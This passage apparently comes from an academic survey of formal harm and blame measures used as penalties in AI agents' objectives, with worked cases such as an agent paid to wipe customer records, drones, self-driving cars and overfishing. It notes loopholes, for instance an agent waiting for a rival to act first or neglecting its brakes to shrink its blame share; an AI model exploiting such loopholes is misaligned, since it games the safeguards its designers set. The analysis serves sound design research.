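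Dawid and Senn would treat the men too, since the drug raises their average chance of recovery. They consider a doctor who gives the drug only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm, which corresponds to a harm weight of 2. For men, the probability of benefit is 0.49 and the probability of harm is 0.21. Since 0.49 is less than 3 × 0.21 = 0.63, the doctor treats none of them, and 21% recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to call this ethical. Any harm weight above 1.33 gives the same result.

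They also doubt that there is a fact about how a patient would have responded to a treatment she did not receive. They think the idea makes sense only if the present state of the world and the laws of physics completely determine the future. Koch and colleagues reply that their results hold even if each patient's response is partly random, since the results require only a joint probability distribution over the outcomes. This answers the mathematical objection, but it doesn't explain what the distribution describes when, as with the two guns, it doesn't reflect any lasting trait.

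Another objection is that the calculation for men works only if the patients in the trial and in the records are alike, even in the treatments they would choose. Dawid and Senn cite an arthritis study called TARGET, in which some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others with ibuprofen. The two parts followed nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed in important ways from the start, and even the results for patients who took lumiracoxib differed between the two parts. Trial patients are likely to differ more from patients who choose their own treatment.

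The men in the example could do better than either rule allows. If the doctor asks each man whether he would choose the drug and follows his wishes, 70 in a hundred recover, 49 with the drug and 21 without it. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) bases a reply to Mueller and Pearl on this. Among men who would decline the drug, giving it raises the death rate from 30% to 100%, so we can find the harm by comparing ordinary death rates within that group.

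Sarvet and Stensrud prove that combined trial data and records show that a treatment kills some people who would have lived without it if and only if the same data also show that it raises the death rate among those who would choose it or among those who would decline it. Mueller and Pearl had compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which they consider indispensable even for analysing real quantities. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that mathematicians have often found ways to do without imaginary numbers.

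The theorem is about whether data can prove that some harm occurs, not how much weight to give it. The trial data on treatment 2 are consistent with no harm, so neither method detects any, yet the causal model gives a harm of 0.1. An agent that knows about the allergy has information the theorem does not cover, and its designer still has to choose λ.

Sarvet and Stensrud endorse neither approach in their earlier paper, but they warn that more people will generally die if policymakers adopt counterfactual criteria. This is because maximising a harm-penalised utility amounts to minimising deaths subject to limits on certain groups of patients, and adding a limit can never lower the minimum number of deaths. They add that nobody could check whether such a policy had succeeded, because no one observes what would have happened to the same patient without it.

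They also question whether medicine follows the principle that counterfactual harm is supposed to express. Withholding a drug from a patient it would kill saves a life, and so does giving it to a patient it would save. The harm-averse rule ranks withholding higher because it treats giving the drug as doing something and withholding it as doing nothing. In medical ethics, a doctor who imposes a risk does no wrong if they meet the standard of due care. A new treatment can meet that standard if trials show that it is no worse on average, even though it may kill some patients who would have lived with the old one.

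Supporters of counterfactual criteria also appeal to American malpractice law, where the test is whether a patient would have avoided a bad outcome but for the doctor's act. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that, on one reading of the cases, a doctor is liable only if it was certain beforehand that the patient would die with the treatment and live without it. Interventional probabilities are enough to establish that certainty.

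Koch and colleagues prove that harm aversion is consistent and identify the assumption on which the two sides differ. Expected utility follows from the standard axioms plus one more, which says that we should be indifferent between two situations with the same action and the same probabilities of what happens after it, regardless of what would have happened under other actions. Dawid and Senn's rule satisfies this axiom, but a harm-averse agent rejects it because the agent cares whether the patients who died would otherwise have lived.

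Coherence does not settle whether to accept the extra axiom, and Koch and colleagues do not claim that it does. They point out that ordinary utilities can also lead to absurd choices in the wrong setting. If switching guns has a disutility greater than that of losing 1/42 of a life, an ordinary expected-utility maximiser also keeps the more dangerous gun. A disutility that large could be reasonable for an expensive treatment, but not for Russian roulette. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a designer who wants a harm weight above zero still has to explain why it suits the decision at hand. Beckers and colleagues note that the medical debate concerns harm to a single individual, where harm aversion is hardest to justify because the same person could gain or lose.

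In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai look for a compromise among additive objectives. They find none when there are only two options, such as treating a patient or not, because every additive objective then ranks policies the same way as some ordinary objective.

Koch and Imai describe a judge with three options, who can release an arrestee, release him under supervision or detain him until trial. They penalise the judge for each more lenient decision that would also have led to no crime. If 80 of every 100 arrestees would commit no crime when released without supervision, supervising everyone restricts 80 people needlessly. An experiment that releases randomly chosen arrestees without supervision can estimate that number. Like the harm penalty, a penalty for crimes that a different decision would have prevented is not additive. An agent in the judge's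 position could learn from experiments how often it restricts people needlessly, but not how often its decisions cause a crime.

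## When someone else would have done it anyway

Suppose a client offers an AI agent a fee to wipe a small company's customer records. If the agent accepts, the company's owner is certain to lose them. If it declines, the client turns to a rival, who wipes them with probability 0.9. This is preemption by a substitute, because the agent's action stops the rival from acting. Let the owner's utility be 1 if she keeps her records and 0 if she loses them. The default action is to decline, and the designated outcome is the loss of the records.

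In nine cases out of ten the owner would have lost the records anyway, so accepting leaves her worse off in only one, and the expected harm is 0.1. Accepting also raises the probability of the loss from 0.9 to 1, so the outcome-based blame is 0.1 as well.

Yet if the agent accepts, it always wipes the records itself. Halpern's 2015 definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the rival did nothing. The records would then have survived without the agent's action, so the agent is a cause of the loss with probability 1. Path-specific harm, which here leaves out the rival's response, is also 1.

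| Measure | Family | Value if the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual harm | harm | 0.1 |
| Outcome-based blame | blame | 0.1 |
| Path-specific harm | harm | 1 |
| Probability of being a cause | blame | 1 |

The main division in this case is within each family. Counterfactual harm and outcome-based blame measure the difference the agent makes to the outcome, while path-specific harm and causation-based blame measure what the agent itself contributes. Suppose the fee is worth 2 and the penalty has a weight of 10. An agent penalised for the difference it makes scores 2 − 1 = 1 for accepting the job, so it accepts. An agent penalised for its contribution scores 2 − 10 = −8, so it declines.

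If the rival steps in with probability q, the difference is 1 − q and the contribution is always 1. The two are equal when there is no rival. When the rival is certain to act, the difference is zero, and the agent will wipe the records for any fee. Adding the owner's utility to the task reward does not change this, because her expected utility doesn't depend on who wipes the records.

### Path-specific harm

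Richens and colleagues define path-specific harm on a diagram of the causal model, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The modeller chooses which arrows count. We then replace the agent's action with the default and work out the consequences, except that an excluded arrow transmits no change. The variable it points to responds as if the variable it comes from still had its actual value. The formula is

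h_g(a, x, y) = Σ P_g(ā would have led to y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where g is the set of arrows that count and P_g is the counterfactual probability in the altered model. If every arrow counts, this is ordinary counterfactual harm, which Richens and colleagues call the total harm. If only the arrow from the action to the outcome counts, it is the direct harm.

They apply it to the case of the two thieves, in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. The model has two equations:

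Eve robs Bob = 1 − Alice robs Bob
Bob keeps his clubs = 1 if neither robs him, and 0 otherwise

Suppose having the clubs is worth 1 to Bob and the default is that Alice does not rob him. To find the total harm, we set Alice's action to this default, 0. Eve then robs Bob, so he has no clubs either way and the harm is 0. To find the direct harm, we also exclude the arrow from Alice to Eve, so Eve does nothing, just as she did when Alice robbed Bob. Bob keeps his clubs, and the harm is 1.

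The total harm is zero because Alice's robbery took Bob's clubs but also prevented another robbery just as bad. When people say she harmed him, they are thinking only of what she did to him.

Statisticians already leave out causal paths for similar reasons. Suppose doctors in a drug trial give extra care to the patients who don't receive the drug. Comparing the two groups then understates the drug's effect, so a researcher who wants to measure that effect excludes the path through the extra care.

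The method also covers a case where someone else repairs the damage. Bob has $1, Alice steals a further K dollars through his credit card, and a colleague gives him K dollars out of pity. The total harm is zero and the direct harm is K. Under the rival definition from Beckers and colleagues, there is no harm if the default utility is the $1 Bob started with, because he still has it. To get a harm of K, the modeller would have to set the default at 1 + K or more, so the benchmark for Bob's well-being would depend on how much Alice stole.

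### Two cases with the same causal model

Excluding the other agent's behaviour is not always right. Richens and colleagues describe two cases in which Alice's action prevents something worse.

In the first case, Bob has $2 in a marketplace, and Eve is about to steal both dollars. Alice steals one first, Bob calls the police, and Eve can no longer rob him. In the second case, Eve has captured Bob and is going to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve, so she shoots Bob, who dies painlessly.

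| | Alice acts | Alice does not act | Alice does not act, and Eve's inaction is held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Bob keeps $1 | Bob keeps nothing | Bob keeps $2 |
| Shot | Bob dies painlessly | Eve tortures Bob to death | Bob lives |
| Bob's utility | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The same equations and utilities describe both cases. In each, the total harm is zero, because Bob's utility is 1 and would otherwise have been 0, and the direct harm is 2 − 1 = 1. Yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob by robbing him, and many would say that she did not harm him by shooting him. No formula that takes only the model and the utilities as input can give both verdicts. Beckers and colleagues' definition cannot either, because with a default utility of 2, both cases count as harm and neither counts as strict harm.

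Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shot, because Alice fires precisely for the effect on Eve, and leaving that effect out would omit her reason for firing. This is sensible, but the model doesn't include her reason. It has a single equation in which Alice acts whenever Eve is present, so someone has to look at each case and decide which causal paths to count.

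A definition of intention might make the choice less arbitrary. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose, roughly, that an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would not have acted had the action left that outcome unchanged. Alice would not shoot Bob if the shot had no effect on the torture, but a thief who wants money would take the dollar whatever Eve was planning. A designer could then count an agent's effect on another agent only when the first agent intends it. But an agent's intentions depend on what it maximises, which includes the penalty.

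Listing Alice's options more fully works better. Once Eve can no longer rob Bob, Alice could return the dollar and leave him with both. Outcome-based blame compares keeping the dollar with this best alternative, so her blame for Bob's loss is 1. In the other case, she cannot keep Bob alive, so her blame for his death is 0. A harm penalty gives the same results if the designer treats keeping the dollar as a separate action, with returning it as the default.

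Measuring harm along the wrong causal path can lead an agent to choose the worse action. Suppose an agent in Alice's position maximises Bob's utility minus λ times the direct harm. Shooting scores 1 − λ and doing nothing scores 0, so when λ is above 1 the agent leaves Bob to the torturer. An agent that penalises total harm shoots at every λ.

A military example from Beckers and colleagues raises the same problem. A drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp that may belong to rebels or to civilian refugees. The rebels are about to attack the refugees and kill them all. The drone considers only the refugees' expected utility, so it bombs the camp, which turns out to be the refugees'. Beckers and colleagues think the drone harmed the refugees, even though the rebels would have killed them anyway.

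Suppose the camp belongs to the rebels with probability 0.1. The refugees then survive with probability 0.1 if the drone bombs it and are certain to die if it does not. Bombing has no total harm and no outcome-based blame, but its direct harm and its probability of causing the refugees' deaths are both 0.9. If the drone maximises the refugees' chance of survival minus λ times the direct harm, it will not bomb once λ exceeds 1/9, even though any refugee who wanted to live would want it to.

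The drone can have harmed the people it killed even if bombing gave them their only chance of survival. But the case for bombing depends heavily on the forecast of the rebels' attack. If the probability of an attack is 0.8 instead of 1, the refugees have a 0.2 chance of surviving if the drone doesn't bomb and a 0.1 chance if it does. Bombing then has a total harm of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

### The drowning soldier

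Measuring an agent's contribution can also lead it to act for no benefit. In the example of the drowning soldier, one of two sharpshooters kills him whatever his officer does:

first sharpshooter fires = 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, and 0 otherwise
second sharpshooter fires = 1 if the officer stays on the bank, and 0 otherwise
soldier lives = 1 if the officer attempts a rescue and neither fires, and 0 otherwise

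If the officer stays on the bank, his outcome-based blame is therefore zero. The total harm is also zero, even if we make a rescue attempt the default on the grounds that officers have a duty to their soldiers.

Halpern's definition still counts staying as a cause of the death, because it lets us hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. Richens and colleagues object that a rescue attempt would make him fire.

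The definition does not count a rescue attempt as a cause of the soldier's death. When the officer attempts a rescue and the first sharpshooter kills the soldier, the soldier would also have died if the officer had stayed, because he would have drowned even if nobody had fired.

| | Officer stays | Officer attempts a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the soldier dies | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome-based blame | 0 | 0 |
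| Probability that the officer's choice is a cause | 1 | 0 |

An agent with a causation-based penalty of weight β would therefore swim out to the soldier whenever the effort and danger lower its utility by less than β, even though this could not save him. Beckers's formula gives the same result because counterfactual NESS also counts staying as a cause, so the officer's degree of responsibility is α if he stays and 0 if he swims. With two snipers who are each certain that the other will shoot, the same term gives each a reason not to shoot, which seems right. The formula treats the officer and the snipers alike because in both cases the outcome is certain and only one of the options is a cause.

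Path-specific harm does better here if the designer applies it consistently. Suppose the default is a rescue attempt and we exclude the officer's effect on both sharpshooters. Each sharpshooter then does what he actually did, so the second still fires, the soldier dies, and the direct harm is zero. The harm becomes 1 only if we exclude the effect on the first sharpshooter and keep the effect on the second. Richens and colleagues compare Halpern's definition to searching every set of paths for the one with the greatest harm. Under a rule that excludes effects on all other agents, the officer does no direct harm, but Alice's theft of the golf clubs still counts as harm. But the rule would also excuse an agent that did harm by getting someone else to act.

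If the first sharpshooter sometimes misses, the officer's decision does matter. Suppose the sharpshooter hits with probability 0.9. A rescue then succeeds one time in ten, and staying on the bank has an outcome-based blame of 0.1. An agent penalised for this blame attempts the rescue if the effort required is less than 0.1β, so the effort it will make depends on the soldier's chance of survival.

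### Jones and Black

Philosophers have discussed substitutes most in connection with free will. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described cases in which a person does something freely even though he could not have avoided it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner adapt one in which Jones poisons Smith's drink and Smith dies. Black, who is watching, also wants Smith dead. If Jones had not used the poison, Black would have given Jones a gun and persuaded him to shoot Smith.

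Black persuades Jones = 1 − Jones poisons Smith
Jones shoots Smith = Black persuades Jones
Smith dies = 1 if Jones poisons or shoots him, and 0 otherwise

The poisoning is an actual cause of the death, because if we hold fixed that Black did not persuade Jones, Smith would have lived if Jones had not poisoned him. Jones's degree of blame is 1 − q, where q is the probability he assigns to Black succeeding. In many versions of the story he has never heard of Black, so q is 0 and he is fully to blame. If he is certain that Black would succeed, his blame is 0, even though he intends to kill Smith.

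Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this is reasonable, and support it with a case they consider more realistic. Jones votes for a candidate whom the army will install even if he loses. If the army were certain to succeed, Jones would bear no blame for the result. They add that nobody could be certain of this, so some blame remains. But voting, unlike poisoning, is normally innocent, so it is easy to agree about the vote and still blame the poisoner.

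Their full account of moral responsibility has three parts: causation, blameworthiness and intention. The poisoner who is certain about Black is not blameworthy in their technical sense, but he still causes the death and intends it. An agent whose objective includes only the blame formula is not restrained by considerations of causation or intention.

Beckers's definition holds Jones responsible whether or not he knows about Black. If he doesn't know, he believes that leaving the drink alone would make Smith's death less likely. If he is certain that Black would succeed, he believes the death is equally likely either way, but he is still responsible because poisoning the drink is a cause of the death and leaving it alone is not. In this story, however, if Jones left the drink alone, he would shoot Smith instead. If we count everything he does, he is a cause of the death either way, so a penalty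 on being a cause gives him no reason to prefer either option.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Williams argues against utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. He describes George, a chemist in poor health who cannot find work. George's wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, but George opposes such weapons. The colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who has no scruples and would push the research along faster.

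In George's case, unlike that of the customer records, refusing makes the bad outcome more likely. Suppose the laboratory completes a weapon with probability 0.4 if George takes the job and 0.6 if the other chemist does. Refusing then has an outcome-based blame of 0.2, and accepting has none. But if George accepts, his own work produces the weapon with probability 0.4. The second assassin in the case of the bomb with two switches had the opposite choice, since he could make himself less likely to be a cause by making the explosion certain. Beckers's definition puts the probability of the outcome first, so it favours accepting the job.

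Utilitarianism also implies that George should accept. Williams doubts that this is right, and traces the verdict to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that we are just as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. If only results matter, it makes no difference whether they come about through somebody else's decision. Williams thinks this leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions.

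In Williams's other, more extreme example, a botanist called Jim arrives in a South American town on an expedition and finds soldiers about to shoot twenty local people. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot them all. Williams accepts that Jim should perhaps shoot, but denies that this is obvious. He also denies that Jim's refusal would make Pedro kill anyone, since Pedro would be acting on his own intentions.

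The man Jim shoots would have died anyway, so the total harm is zero, and the other nineteen benefit. If we exclude Jim's effect on Pedro, the direct harm is one death. An agent that counts each life as 1 and subtracts λ times the direct harm scores 19 − λ for shooting and 0 for refusing. If λ is above 19, it refuses and all twenty die.

Williams argues that a utilitarian cannot justify George's refusal by its less obvious effects. If George would feel guilty about taking a job that utilitarianism recommends, his guilt is a mistake by utilitarian standards and should count for little or nothing. Taking the job might also set a bad example, but George is not prominent enough for many people to follow it.

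The philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, takes these effects more seriously. He recognizes that the excuse would permit a great deal, since someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer. But he thinks refusing often does make a difference. A scientist who refuses weapons work might do something more useful instead, and his rivals for the job may not care whether their work is useful. Refusing on principle can also make such work a little less respectable, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and secretly worked slowly, he would have to deceive his colleagues constantly, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life.

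Small effects can also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. When a few people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, and more people sell. One person's refusal might likewise make others more likely to refuse.

These reasons may not outweigh those on the other side. Glover imagines a scientist who has a large family, has almost no chance of other work, and is so obscure that nobody notices what he does. He concludes that in such a case we should accept that it makes no difference who does the job.

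Glover considers and rejects an alternative he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a line in Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture: lies may enter the world and even dominate it, but not through me. A penalty on an agent's own contribution has much the same effect. Glover objects that people who follow the principle keep their own hands clean to the detriment of others, and that it depends on a disputed moral distinction between acting and failing to act. If Jim refuses and Pedro shoots the same man, then under the principle this is much better than Jim shooting him, though the man dies either way.

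Williams bases his argument on integrity rather than on that distinction, which he considers important but too unclear to settle hard cases. In his view, our feelings about what we can live with are part of our moral outlook, and we lose part of ourselves if we treat them as mere discomforts to weigh against other things. Glover replies that we can reject a feeling after reflection without losing part of ourselves. For example, someone revolted by animal experiments might consider what the experiments contribute to medicine and decide that the first reaction was exaggerated.

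The appeal to integrity is of little use to someone designing an agent's objective, because it defends commitments a person already has, and the designer is still deciding which ones the agent will have. Glover also makes a more relevant distinction between judging actions and judging people. He says that we can admire a man who cannot bring himself to shoot, even if we think he ought to. A strong reluctance to kill usually has good results, so someone who cares only about results should still encourage it, knowing that it will sometimes lead to the wrong decision. A designer is in a similar position, because she chooses one penalty for many decisions.

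On this view, the main weakness of penalizing an agent only for the difference it makes is that the penalty depends on a guess about what someone else would do. Suppose the agent asked to wipe the records believes that the rival would step in with probability 0.9, when the true figure is 0.5. It computes a penalty of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and accepts the fee of 2. The correct penalty is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it should have declined. The client also has a reason to exaggerate how many rivals are waiting. A penalty on the agent's own contribution does not depend on this guess.

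Glover's last conclusion is that when we accept the excuse, we should sometimes keep quiet about it. He is responding to the worry that most people would misuse the excuse because they reason carelessly and in their own favour. An agent with many users could not keep such a rule secret for long, because users could try different requests and see which ones it accepts.

People often answer the excuse by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover reports a reply from the philosopher David Lyons. If we describe the action fully, the question becomes what would happen if everyone took such a job whenever somebody else would otherwise take it, and again nothing would change. Other philosophers limit how much of other people's behaviour the description may include. Glover thinks this can lead to disaster, as when a country disarms because it would be good if every country did, and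 its armed neighbours destroy it.

The question matters more when the possible substitutes share an objective. Suppose the client can approach a line of agents in turn, each with a weight of 10 on outcome-based blame and each knowing how the others decide. The last agent has no substitute, so its blame for accepting is 1, and it declines the fee of 2. This leaves the agent before it without a substitute too, and by the same reasoning every agent declines. If the line has no end, two patterns are stable. The agents all decline if each expects the next to decline, and they all accept if each expects the next to accept, because accepting then carries no blame.

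A designer who supplies every agent in the line could prevent the loss by penalising contribution instead, since each agent would then decline regardless of what it expected the others to do. She has less control if the line also includes other companies' agents. If even one agent has no penalty, then under outcome-based blame every agent the client approaches before it can accept with zero blame, because the owner would lose her records even if they declined.

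## When several agents bring about the outcome together

Suppose the client who wants the customer records wiped hires the agent and its rival at the same time. Either can wipe the records alone, and the rival does so with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does. If both act simultaneously, the loss is overdetermined. The owner again loses her records with probability 1 if the agent accepts and 0.9 if it declines, so the expected harm and the outcome-based blame are still 0.1.

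Path-specific harm was 1 when the rival was only a substitute, because the designer could leave out the rival's response to the agent. Now the rival acts regardless of what the agent does, so there is no response to leave out. In nine cases out of ten the records would be gone even without the agent, so the path-specific harm falls to 0.1.

Causation-based blame stays much higher. When both act, the agent's degree of responsibility, as Chockler and Halpern define it, is 1/2, because changing only the rival's action would make the loss depend on the agent. When the rival does nothing, the agent's degree of responsibility is 1. The rival acts with probability 0.9, so the expected degree is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

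| Measure, if the agent accepts | Rival acts only if the agent declines | Rival acts regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual harm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Outcome-based blame | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Path-specific harm | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected degree of responsibility | 1 | 0.55 |

With the same fee of 2 and penalty weight of 10, an agent with any of the first three penalties now accepts. An agent penalised for its degree of responsibility scores 2 − 5.5 = −3.5 and declines. A client who knew that an agent avoided path-specific harm could get the records wiped by hiring both agents at once instead of one after the other.

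Penalizing agents by their degree of responsibility also leaves loopholes. If the rival's command reaches the server first, the records are already gone and the agent's degree is 0. An agent paid just for trying could therefore wait for the rival to go first, which would lower its expected degree to 0.1. The client could also hire more agents. If ten agents are each certain that the other nine will act, each has a degree of 1/10 and a penalty of 1, so all ten accept the fee of 2.

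### The fishermen

Outcome-based blame shrinks even faster as the number of agents grows. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If at least 10 of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each thinks it very likely that at least 10 others will overfish and sees nothing to gain from restraint, so they all overfish and the fish die.

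A fisherman's choice changes the outcome only if exactly nine others overfish. If he expects each of the other 99 to overfish independently with probability 0.2, his outcome-based blame is the chance that exactly nine do, which is about 0.0017. His blame would be highest, but still below 0.14, if he put the probability at 1/11. A harm penalty has the same weakness, because his overfishing leaves the others worse off only when exactly nine of them overfish.

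We cannot fix this by substituting the beliefs he should have had, as we might for a drunk driver, because his beliefs were correct. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who discuss a similar case, find it disconcerting that every fisherman could bear much less than an equal share of the blame. If we treat the fishermen as a single agent, its blame is close to 1, since together they could have saved the fish.

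### Dividing the group's blame

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore blame the group first and then divide the blame among its members. They compare what happened with what the group could have brought about by coordinating, for example by installing sensors or lobbying for a legal limit on catches. For each alternative they calculate

(P(bad) − P(bad under the alternative)) × (1 − (extra cost)/N)

and the group's blame is the largest value, or zero if no alternative would have helped. As in the formula for one agent, N sets how much cost matters. If sensors would have cut the probability of losing the fish from 1 to 0.1 at a cost of one fifth of N, the group's blame is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination may cost almost N, and the blame is then close to zero.

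To divide the blame they use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group produces jointly. Imagine the agents joining the group one at a time in a random order. Each agent's share is the average amount by which its arrival raises the group's blame. No other rule meets all three of these conditions:

- the shares add up to the blame of the whole group
- renaming the agents makes no difference
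- if an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large there

In Friedenberg and Halpern's main example, a committee of seven votes on a bill that everyone agrees should pass. The bill needs four votes but fails because five members vote no. One of the five believed that each of the other six would vote yes with probability 0.6, that members could raise these probabilities by pressuring one another, and that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000. Given these beliefs, the committee's blame is about 0.39 and her share is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500, her share would be 0.120. A member with the original beliefs who voted yes still has a share of 0.022, because she could have pressured the others. An agent penalized for its share of the blame would therefore have a reason to lobby other agents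 as well as to behave well itself.

The fishermen example shows how such shares would work as a penalty. Suppose coordination costs nothing and each fisherman knows how many others are overfishing. The table gives the blame assigned to each fisherman who overfishes.

| Number overfishing | Outcome-based blame | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/10 |
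| 11 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| 100 | 0 | 1/91 | 1/100 |

Suppose the extra catch from overfishing is worth 1. With outcome-based blame, a fisherman who knows that the other 99 are overfishing will join them, however large the blame weight β is, but with Shapley shares he will not join them once β exceeds 100. Then only one outcome is stable, meaning that nobody would gain by changing his own decision: exactly nine fishermen overfish, and the fish survive.

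However, the Shapley share is a weak deterrent when one fisherman's choice decides the outcome. If nine are already overfishing, a tenth destroys the stock. Outcome-based blame and the degree of responsibility both penalize him by the full β, but the Shapley share penalizes him by only β/10. The degree of responsibility is also slightly higher than the Shapley share when all 100 overfish, so it is the better penalty here.

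The Shapley share is low because the shares must add up to the group's blame. That condition suits a court dividing damages, but the penalties in several agents' objectives need not add up to a fixed total. Friedenberg and Halpern mention joint and several liability, under which an injured person can recover the full damages from any one of the wrongdoers. A designer could likewise assign the group's full blame to every fisherman who overfishes, and any β above 1 would then protect the fish.

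All of this assumes that the group could have coordinated. If ten of the boats belong to people whom nobody can persuade, the group cannot save the fish, so its blame and each agent's share of it are zero.

### Two cars on snow

Mu and Najib put Shapley shares directly into each agent's objective. In their example of two self-driving vehicles at a slippery junction, the probability of a crash depends on which of them brake:

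| | Second vehicle brakes | Second vehicle does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| First vehicle brakes | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| First vehicle does not brake | 0.6 | 1 |

Suppose neither vehicle brakes. The probability of a crash would have been 0.8 lower if only the first had braked, and 0.4 lower if only the second had. These figures are the vehicles' outcome-based blame, and also their expected harm if braking is the default and a crash counts as a loss of 1. They add up to 1.2, but the probability would have been only 0.88 lower if both had braked.

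A vehicle's Shapley share is the average of how much its braking lowers the probability when the other vehicle does not brake and when it does. For the first vehicle, these reductions are 0.8 and 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48, so its share is 0.64. For the second, they are 0.4 and 0.08, so its share is 0.24. The two shares sum to 0.88.

The same calculation applies to the customer records. The agent makes a difference of 0.1 given what the rival is likely to do, and would make a difference of 1 if the rival did nothing. The average is 0.55, which equals the expected degree of responsibility. Shapley shares raise the penalty when either agent could cause the loss alone, and lower it at the junction, where one vehicle's braking matters most if the other fails to brake.

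Since each vehicle's share depends on what the other does, Mu and Najib look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither agent could do better by changing only its own. Suppose that not braking saves either vehicle time worth 1, that λ is 10, and that the vehicles' own losses in a crash do not count. The first vehicle's share for not braking is at least 0.48, so its penalty would be at least 4.8 and it brakes. The second vehicle's share for not braking is then only 0.08, so its penalty is 0.8 and it does not brake. This is the only equilibrium, and the vehicles crash with probability 0.2. If λ is above 12.5, both brake and the probability falls to 0.12.

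Other cases have several equilibria, some of them bad. If the client offers each agent a fee of 6 to wipe the records and λ is 10, each accepts if it expects the other to accept, because its share is then 1/2 and its penalty is 5. If each expects the other to decline, both decline, because an agent that accepted alone would have a share of 1 and a penalty of 10. With a fee of 2, both decline whatever they expect.

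Mu and Najib prove that the shares add up to the avoidable part of the outcome's probability, that agents who contribute equally have equal shares, and that an agent who contributes nothing has none. They also prove that, if the outcome consists of reaching or avoiding certain states, a computer can find an equilibrium using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The computation may still take a very long time, because the number of possible groups doubles with every extra agent. An equilibrium can also still leave a high risk of a crash.

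Another of their propositions, that an agent's share never falls when the outcome is defined more broadly, is false. If both agents wipe the records, the first agent's share is 1 for the outcome "the first agent wipes the records" but 1/2 for "someone wipes the records". A designer who penalizes the broader outcome instead of the narrower one therefore halves the first agent's penalty.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* objects that Shapley shares put more blame on agents who contribute more to a task. At the junction, the first vehicle gets more of the blame because it has better brakes. If its brakes were as poor as the second vehicle's, its share would fall from 0.64 to 0.32. An agent in charge of its own maintenance could reduce its penalty by neglecting its brakes, unless the model treated that neglect as one of the agent's choices.

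### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

Under some strict definitions of responsibility, an outcome may have no responsible agent. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, hold an agent responsible only if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Outcomes for which no agent meets this test form a responsibility gap.

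When an outcome is overdetermined, there can be a gap in which no agent is responsible for it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes two factories on a river where 15 kg of a pollutant is enough to kill the fish. If each factory has 10 kg and both dump it, both are responsible, since either could have saved the fish by not dumping. If each has 20 kg and both dump it at the same time, neither is responsible, since the fish would have died even if one had not dumped.

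An agent that runs one of the larger factories and is penalised only for responsibility in this sense would dump its waste for any gain, however small. Penalising it for outcome-based blame would deter it a little more, unless it was certain that the other factory would dump.

The gap narrows if the factories decide in turn and the second can see what the first has done. Suppose dumping is worth 2 to each factory and β is 10. If they decide at the same time, both dump if each is sure the other will. If they decide in turn and the first doesn't dump, the second doesn't either, because its blame for dumping would be 1. The first factory can foresee this, so its blame for dumping is also 1, and it doesn't dump.

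If the first factory dumps anyway, the fish die and nobody is responsible in the strict sense, because the first factory could not have guaranteed their survival and the second decides too late to save them. Jiang and Naumov call the first factory second-order responsible, because if it had held back, the second would have been responsible for any deaths. They extend the idea to higher orders and prove that, when n agents each act once in a fixed order and could together have avoided the outcome, at least one of them is responsible at some order up to n. A penalty for second-order responsibility could stop the first factory from dumping even if the second was certain to do so. The fish would still die, but the second factory would be responsible.

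*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) shows that deciding in turn does not close every responsibility gap. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the prisoner dies and nobody is responsible. The board could not have guaranteed his survival, because the governor might have refused, and the governor cannot overrule the board. The same gap exists if the governor decides first. An agent in the board's position that is penalised for outcome-based blame still has some reason to support the prisoner. If the governor would agree with probability 0.3, the blame for refusing is 0.3, so the agent supports clemency if doing so reduces its utility, before the blame penalty, by less than 0.3β.

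Closing a responsibility gap can also make a bad outcome easier to bring about. Naumov and Tao describe the procedure for launching American nuclear missiles, in which the President gives the order and two officers must turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If the country has been attacked and the missiles don't launch, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch.

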